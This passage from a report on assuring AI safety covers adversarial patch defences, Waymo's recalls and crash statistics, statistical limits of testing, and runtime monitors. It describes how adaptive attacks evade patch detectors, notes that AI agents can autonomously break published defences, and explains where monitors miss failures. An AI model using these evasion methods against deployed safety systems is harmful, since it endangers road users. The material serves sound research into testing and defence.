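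The evidence on object detectors is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against 94 types of patches digitally inserted into existing pictures and 30 types in physical tests. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. For example, one defence, LGS, detects areas where pixel values change abruptly, so the attacker makes the patch smoother. But two other defences detect properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses these properties weakens the patch.

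A defence called PAD also held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a complex model that makes attacks hard to optimise. This is weaker evidence of security, because someone may find a better way to optimise them. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels over 400 metres in that time. In physical tests, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture.

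Better training data helped some of these defences. Zheng and colleagues retrained a defence called SAC on their collection and tested it on pictures with a type of patch absent from the training data. The average precision for detecting people rose from 4 to 71 percent. With another retrained defence, it rose only from 18 to 22 percent on the same patches. The tests did not include patches adapted to the retrained defences.

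*Learning to Verify* (2026) offers a more favourable result. Its detector let through substantially fewer attacks than rival detectors, even when each attack targeted the detector it faced. The tests used small pictures and allowed the detector to reject 5 percent of clean inputs. At that rate, a car camera taking 30 pictures a second would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. The comparison also depends on how well the attacks were designed, and other researchers have not yet tested the detector with their own.

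Adapting an attack used to require an expert, but AI agents can now do part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of defences from real research code and 87 percent of simplified exercises. On the real code, Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 percent. Current models are considerably more capable than either, so they would probably break a larger share.

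### Are adversarial errors unavoidable?

The record of broken defences could mean that researchers have not yet found the right method, or that none exists. Some adversarial errors are provably unavoidable, but only under certain assumptions.

One argument uses the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose inputs are random noise, with every pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a model errs on a share p of the inputs, the share of inputs that lie within a distance r of an error is at least

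Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1 percent, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.3 of an error. A typical input with 150,528 values has a length of about 388, so a change of 0.6 percent of that length is enough to reach the error. Greater accuracy hardly helps. With one error in a billion, the distance is still only 6.0, or about 1.5 percent of the length. The only escape is to make no errors at all.

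The result holds for every classifier, regardless of training, but it assumes that the inputs are spread out like noise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, and most combinations of pixel values never occur. If pictures varied in only ten independent ways, a typical length would be 3.2, and anyone would notice a change of 2.3. An attacker can also make changes that no natural photograph contains, but the theorem does not make the resulting errors unavoidable, since a model could in principle learn to ignore such changes.

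Human vision is the best-known reason to doubt that the theorem applies to photographs. The theorem covers every classifier, including the brain, so if it applied, people would constantly misidentify objects after changes they could barely see. They generally do not, so much greater robustness must be possible.

However, people also misclassify some attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model had misclassified. Assuming that people would recognise every picture the model had classified correctly, they estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent, compared with the model's 74 percent. They classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else, so no classifier should be expected to give the original label. Excluding these pictures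 raises the figures to 96 percent for people and 79 percent for the model.

Three people are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the model. An attacker who could calculate gradients for a human brain might fool people much more often. The comparison therefore shows that the model makes avoidable errors, but it doesn't show how well human vision would withstand attacks designed to fool it.

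Even if a robust model is possible, current methods may never produce it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. This is an unproven extrapolation from one type of network on one small dataset. They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors. They conclude that progress depends on more efficient training algorithms and better network designs rather than on scaling up current training.

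## What do accidents and recalls show?

Laboratory tests measure how often a model makes errors, but not how often those errors endanger people once it is in use. Some of the most detailed public records of such danger are about Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet. Two US agencies investigate its cars: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they may drive, and reports this to NHTSA.

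### Stopped school buses

US drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the incident. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

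Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and November, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district counted 19 by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In the letter, the district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours. Waymo refused, according to the district.

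Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software. One is meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what other road users will do, and Waymo changed it in an August 2025 release. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars waiting for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. The rule against blocking had not caused this behaviour until the new predictions triggered it at the wrong moment. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a similar interaction.

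This explanation may not cover every case, because any Atlanta incident before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo also argues that the danger was limited because the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. It knew of no collisions.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Austin's school district complained that five of its 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In December, Waymo's chief safety officer said the fix had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

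The violations continued. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three other vehicles drove past the bus, and the car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it.

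The software had behaved cautiously until then, stopping the car and requesting help. The November fix was for cases where the software moved the car because it judged that the car was blocking a bus, so it would not have corrected a wrong answer from a person. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, which suggests that human drivers often make the same mistake on that road.

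On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the following year. Most incidents would then have happened after the fix, even though the rate fell from 10 a month to 2.5. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports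 that the real totals are confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with NHTSA's figures.

Austin's figures suggest a modest early improvement. The district's count of violations had risen from 19 to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five violations in eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week. Leaving out three weeks of holidays, the rate is roughly one a week.

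Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB was looking into another Austin incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, so the claim fits the known cases. Before the fix, Waymo had received 12 citations for this behaviour in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. If the claim is complete and the authorities kept issuing citations as before, the cars have improved a great deal, although a car can pass a bus without Waymo receiving a citation.

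In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*), Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses before the district reduced the number. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit 54 in a 36-week school year, or about 0.5 percent of 10,000. They would be better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 0.5 percent of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the kind of figure this comparison needs.

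### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and warns that a car can go out of control on a flooded road.

As in the school bus cases, the software detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so a better camera or more flood images would not have prevented the failure. The software needed a rule or a learned preference for stopping when the depth of the water was uncertain. However, a car that stops at every large puddle on a fast road may cause a rear-end collision.

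Waymo's first remedy left that decision unchanged. It narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather information and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This protects the cars only if somebody foresees the flood. On 20 May, a storm flooded Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a warning, and an empty Waymo car got stuck before the company's own safeguards took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

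A Waymo passenger in Atlanta got stuck three times on one trip. Her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The software may not have recognised the water, or it may have detected the water and judged it shallow enough to cross. The passenger's account is not enough to determine which happened.

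Waymo suspended its service in six cities after that week's storms. On 18 November, it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). The recall concerned faster roads, so the jams on city streets do not necessarily mean the same defect had returned.

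### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's third recall in seven months covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes on 18 May. The Bay Area incidents may have been failures of perception or of decision, because Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

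All 13 incidents happened on three days. Human drivers also make mistakes at badly marked closures, but they differ in experience and attention. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one car makes an error at a closure, the next is likely to make the same one. This is a common-cause failure across the fleet. It also makes the error rate hard to estimate, because seven cars that make the same error on one day are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

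Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software in June, and resumed the trips on the 25th. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too. It said the November encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

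The DMV stressed that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In all three recalls, related incidents followed the first remedy. One explanation is that school buses, floods and construction zones each cover many different situations, and developers can only test a correction on those they think of. Avoiding the January bus incident, for example, required a correct answer from a remote worker, while the original fault had not involved one.

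Waymo stopped freeway trips while it looked for the causes of the construction zone incidents, but it kept its cars on Austin's streets during school bus hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend service if there is documented proof that its cars are breaking road rules. He treats this as a question people can discuss before the NTSB publishes its final report.

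### Cars that stop in traffic

In December 2025, power cuts in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in traffic, which caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. This was an availability failure, in which a system stops providing its service when people need it. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

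Designers of driverless cars usually treat stopping as the safe response to a problem. That is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, since other traffic can go around it. But if a shared cause such as a power cut stops a hundred cars at once, they can block the routes that ambulances and fire engines need. People may also need those services more than usual during a power cut. A safety analysis that considers only one car would miss this hazard.

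### Comparisons with human drivers

Researchers need crash rates, not individual cases like these, to tell whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. Waymo says that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

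Such a percentage is more certain when it is based on more crashes. Suppose robotaxis had five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 55. The reduction is 91 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 97 percent. If the robotaxis had 50 crashes and human drivers would have had 550, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 88 and 93 percent. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which provides a lot of evidence about common crashes but less about the rarest and most severe ones.

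The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

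The comparison also depends on whether robotaxis and human drivers face the same conditions. Waymo suspends its service in some storms, while many people keep driving. If human drivers had one crash per million miles in ordinary weather and three in storms, and drove 5 percent of their miles in storms, their average would be 1.1. A robotaxi exactly as safe as a human driver that never drove in storms would have a rate of 1 and appear 9 percent safer. Differences in roads and times of day could distort the comparison further. Still, a 9 percent effect would explain only a small part of a 91 percent reduction, so the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is fairly strong.

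But a low overall crash rate, like high average accuracy, can hide a dangerous weakness. Waymo reports no collisions in the school bus incidents covered by its recall or in the November construction zone incidents, so none of them would raise its crash rate. If a car passes a stopped bus 100 times and no child steps out, the crash statistics are the same as if it had waited each time. Regulators therefore have reason to act on a repeated violation before anybody gets hurt, even if the company's overall crash rate is low.

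### Would a person have done better?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so it is about 82 percent lower at 6 mph than at 14 mph.

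In the model, the human driver and the Waymo car start at the same speed. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children were arriving at school. If braking at a constant rate slows a car from 17 to 6 mph, the same braking would stop a car that starts at 15 mph within the same distance. A driver who approached 2 mph more slowly and reacted as fast as the Waymo car would therefore not have hit the child. At 17 mph, a driver who looked away for a moment would have hit her harder than the robotaxi did.

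NHTSA is therefore investigating how the cars are supposed to behave near schools, including their speed, as well as how fast this one braked. NHTSA first said that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later found that she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at an intersection, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A driver might expect someone to get out of a vehicle queuing outside a school.

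In medicine, it is even harder to say what would have happened without the AI. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss 20 of 200 tumours. With software, they find ten of those 20 but miss five others because the software marks the scans as normal. They now miss 15 tumours instead of 20, but the software has harmed five patients, whose files may look exactly like those of the ten whose tumours the radiologists would have missed anyway. Researchers could measure the overall effect by comparing large groups of patients diagnosed with and without the software, but an investigator with a single file could rarely tell whether the software caused the miss.

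Counting medical device recalls does not solve this problem. A manufacturer may recall a scanner with AI software because of a loose cable, and may never recall software that misses one tumour in 20, if that is the accuracy it promised.

### Incidents that nobody records

Investigators learn about failures in different ways. NHTSA learned of the Santa Monica collision from a report by Waymo, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), but it opened the school bus investigation because of a media report. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could count violations precisely. A district without cameras might have recorded none, even if the cars behaved the same way. The attempt to pass the police vehicles in November became widely known through a video on social media.

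Waymo can also find incidents through its own monitoring, which identified the first known case of the August software fault. That case never led to a citation. Outsiders can't tell how many cases such monitoring misses. When both the software and the radiologist overlook a tumour, there is no video or damaged car to reveal the error. It may never be discovered, or only months later, when the patient comes back with symptoms.

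## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Before a new system has any accident records, a regulator has to decide whether it may go into service. Engineers can run the system in realistic conditions beforehand and count its failures. If they see none, a short calculation gives the failure rate they can rule out.

### The 3/p rule

Let p be the probability of a failure in one unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour of flight or a scan. If the units are independent, the probability of completing n of them without a failure is

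(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need a test that a system with rate p would pass only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3/p.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock considered this impossible before the cars go on sale, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Waymo's cars covered two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate would need a little over two and a half years. But those cars were already carrying passengers, so their mileage was not a test before deployment.

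Aircraft makers have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours, or 34 years with 10,000 units running continuously. The target is not excessive, because even if one critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

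Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could demonstrate such rates for complex software. Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculating that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They used a stricter target, one failure in ten billion hours, but counted only the average time to the first failure, 1/p, rather than 3/p.

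A system that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. If one death occurs, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Showing that cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, unless they are far safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for three claims, all with 95 percent confidence:

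| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20 percent, if it is close to this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is in fact 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

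The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement. For a 5 percent improvement in the death rate, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles. The US death rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

Testers can reach more modest targets. To show that scan software misses fewer than one tumour in 1,000, they need about 3,000 scans with tumours and no misses. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that even this is demanding. Testers have to draw the cases at random from the conditions of actual use and have a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right. If the reference diagnoses come from radiologists who overlooked the same tumours as the software, the test will count those misses as correct answers.

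### Evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule ignores everything engineers know about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods let them include this knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and represent an assessor's prior belief about that rate by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

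((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an assessor who starts with no knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure then gives a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 hours without a failure. A 50 percent chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Prior knowledge closes this gap only if it is very strong. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance, after a 1,000-hour test, that the system will run for a million hours without failing. With a still at 1, b has to be 999,000. This means the assessor must have believed before the test that the system had an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, so the test has added hardly anything.

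For conventional software, engineers can justify strong beliefs about a program by examining its design and showing that it meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby describe conservative Bayesian inference, a method that needs only a limited claim about the software and assumes the worst about everything else. If engineers are 95 percent confident that the software has no dangerous faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. Most of this assurance comes from the engineers' confidence, because the test only lowers the maximum risk of a failure in those 10n hours from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent.

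Engineers cannot examine a trained component in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand its inner workings well enough, so the 95 percent figure would have little basis. A developer's good record is also weak evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all n earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92 percent, and the formula applies only if the new product is similar to the old ones.

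The remaining doubt can dominate the risk. In a talk on work with two colleagues, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagined that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while 10 percent turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

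about 10,000 times the certified figure. Safe flights soon reduce this risk, because a model that crashes once in 100 flights would be very unlikely to complete 1,000. They are slower to expose a moderately bad model. If the bad models instead crash once in 10,000 flights, the risk starts at about 10⁻⁵ and is still about 9 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 safe flights.

Strigini therefore sees value in a backup claim, such as evidence that the accident probability is below 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong. A backup claim limits the damage that a mistaken analysis could cause during early operation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars, finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing. It also shows that naive attempts to be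 conservative can produce overoptimistic results.

### Simulation and milder events

A simulator can run thousands of virtual cars at once and present dangerous situations far more often than they occur on real roads. But the results are evidence about failure rates only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the real system fail and engineers know how often each situation occurs in real driving. Suppose a virtual fleet drives ten billion miles without a fatal crash, but the simulator doesn't model glare, which causes one fatal crash per 50 million miles. The real cars would have fatal crashes at nearly twice the human rate, and simulating more miles without glare would not reveal the problem.

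Deliberately difficult tests can provide conservative evidence of reliability. Suppose a system fails in one in a million easy situations and one in 10,000 hard ones. If 1 percent of situations in service are hard, compared with 50 percent in the test, the system fails about 25 times as often in the test as in service. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) state in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this argument requires engineers to have identified the hard situations correctly, and the system to be as likely to fail in each type of situation during the test as in service. People may misjudge what is hard for a trained model, since a scene that looks easy to them can contain an object that was not in the model's training data.

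Engineers can also use milder events as a substitute for deaths because they are more common. As the table shows, a fleet can demonstrate a human-level injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone. To draw conclusions about deaths, engineers have to assume that driverless cars have the same ratio of mild to severe events as human drivers, who had about 71 reported injuries per death. If driverless cars caused half as many injuries as human drivers but each injury was three times as likely to be fatal, they would kill 50 percent more people.

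Some developers count disengagements, the times a safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* rejects safety claims based on extrapolating the trend in these counts. The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the software, and it may fall because drivers have come to trust the software too much or because the company has chosen easier routes.

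### Mileage gained in service

A company can also start with a small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Suppose the whole fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence and the factor of ten from conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin. The first year's experience then supports using more vehicles in the second year.

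Koopman criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when engineers have justified confidence beforehand, but objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that exposing early users to more risk is ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. This condition is hard to meet for a car that depends on a trained model, because engineers lack that prior confidence.

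Miles driven in service are evidence about future driving only if the system and its surroundings stay similar. Millions of miles in Phoenix are weak evidence about driving in Boston snow. The miles also have to be reasonably independent. A thousand cars that pass the same crossing every day test the software there many times, but provide little evidence about how it handles a crossing none of them has visited.

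### Why updates weaken earlier evidence

Strictly speaking, an updated system is a new system with no mileage. Salako and colleagues note that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. If a company that drives two million miles a week changed its software every month, each version would cover fewer than nine million miles. Even if nobody died, the company could only use the 3/p rule to show that the death rate was below about 35 per 100 million miles, roughly 32 times the human rate.

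Salako and colleagues consider the standard's rule too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They propose that assessors count the old evidence but state how confident they are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version causes one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and there is a 5 percent chance that an update raises this to one per million. The expected rate is then

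0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ per mile,

or six times the old rate, although the update is probably harmless.

A change to one part of the software can make another part misbehave, as happened in Waymo's school bus failures. In conventional software, engineers can often confine a change to one module and check its connections to the rest. Retraining a neural network can change most of its parameters at once, so it is harder to argue that it still behaves the same way in old situations.

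Removing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures recorded while engineers tested and repaired a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a small experimental program and estimated that it would take 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed before the program met an aviation reliability target.

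Companies should still correct known faults. Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing before use cannot establish the low failure rates that avionics requires. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model of his in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. An update can therefore make the cars safer while leaving engineers less certain how safe they are.

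### Why the estimate fails against an attacker

All these estimates assume that the situations in service resemble those in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby list security exposure among the things that can break this assumption. For example, a rare combination of clothing and light might make a detector miss a pedestrian once in ten million encounters, but attackers who learned to reproduce that combination could cause the miss whenever they chose.

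If attackers are present in a share s of encounters and succeed with probability q, the failure rate in service is about

p + s × q,

where p is the rate without an attack. With p at one in ten million, s at one in 100,000 and q at 90 percent, the rate is about 91 times p. Ordinary test driving can measure p but not s, which depends on people's motives and can rise suddenly when somebody publishes a working method.

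A flaw's rarity doesn't prevent an attacker from finding it either. Finding this one with random inputs would take ten million attempts on average, but an attacker who uses the model's responses to guide the search may need fewer than 1,000.

Evidence of security therefore has to describe the attacker as well as how often the system fails. Testers should record what the attacker knew about the system, which parts they could reach, what equipment they used, how long they needed and how often the finished attack worked. An attack that takes a team a year and works on one car at close range poses a different risk from one that a single person can send to a whole fleet, even if both succeed 90 percent of the time.

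Testers could apply the 3/p rule to attacks and conclude from 3,000 independent failed attempts that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. This conclusion would hold only for attackers who use the same methods. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used adapted attacks to break language model defences that had done well in earlier tests. The effort needed to break a system can also fall as tools improve, so a measurement made today may become outdated even if the system's software doesn't change.

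### What testing can establish before deployment

Testing can establish moderate failure rates if the software stays fixed and the tests cover a representative sample of conditions. A fleet of 1,000 test cars running continuously could demonstrate fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours in about four months, but it could not demonstrate fewer than one per billion hours in any practical time. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) likewise argues that successful operation before deployment cannot provide enough assurance for systems with the strictest requirements.

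Designers can reduce how much they need to prove about the AI component by adding a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that takes over when the component fails. Suppose the component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails once in 100,000 times when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a billion hours. Testers could check the two rates separately with about 30,000 hours of driving and 300,000 trials of the fallback.

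But these tests do not show that the failures are independent. If 1 percent of the component's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as a fault in a shared camera, the joint rate is about one per million hours, 1,000 times the target. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. They add that measuring this dependence from the whole system's behaviour would again require an impractical amount of testing. Engineers therefore have to use the design to justify the claim of independence, for instance by giving the fallback its own sensors and a different way of detecting danger.

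## Can a monitor catch a failure in time?

A fallback with its own sensors is useful only if something activates it when the AI component fails. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the AI component during operation and can raise an alarm or hand control to the fallback. A monitor that could always determine whether an output was correct could replace the AI component. Engineers therefore build monitors that check something easier, such as the weather or how fast an object appears to move. Each of these checks misses some failures.

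### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check whether the system is within its operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for software that finds the runway in camera pictures during landing. The domain requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within certain angles of the approach path. The monitor takes the aircraft's position and tilt from data that other instruments would supply in flight. Engineers can verify and certify simple rules like these. But the domain also requires clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the data contained no weather information. When the researchers added artificial fog to the pictures, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

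A monitor could use a camera to look for fog, but the National Academies committee points out that it would be subject to errors in the camera software. Even a perfect monitor of this type would miss every error that occurs inside the domain.

Novelty monitors compare each input with the training data. Dario and colleagues built one that measures a picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It raises an alarm if any of these falls outside the usual range for the training pictures. This can catch fog, blur or a noisy sensor, but it could miss an overturned trailer on a sunny day, because the picture's brightness and edges may be ordinary.

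More elaborate novelty monitors use a neural network to compare what the pictures show. According to the National Academies committee, these can't be perfect either, because a network learns to represent only the aspects of a picture that its training task requires. For example, if everyone in the training pictures walks upright, the network may not represent posture, in which case the monitor would not flag a person crawling across the road.

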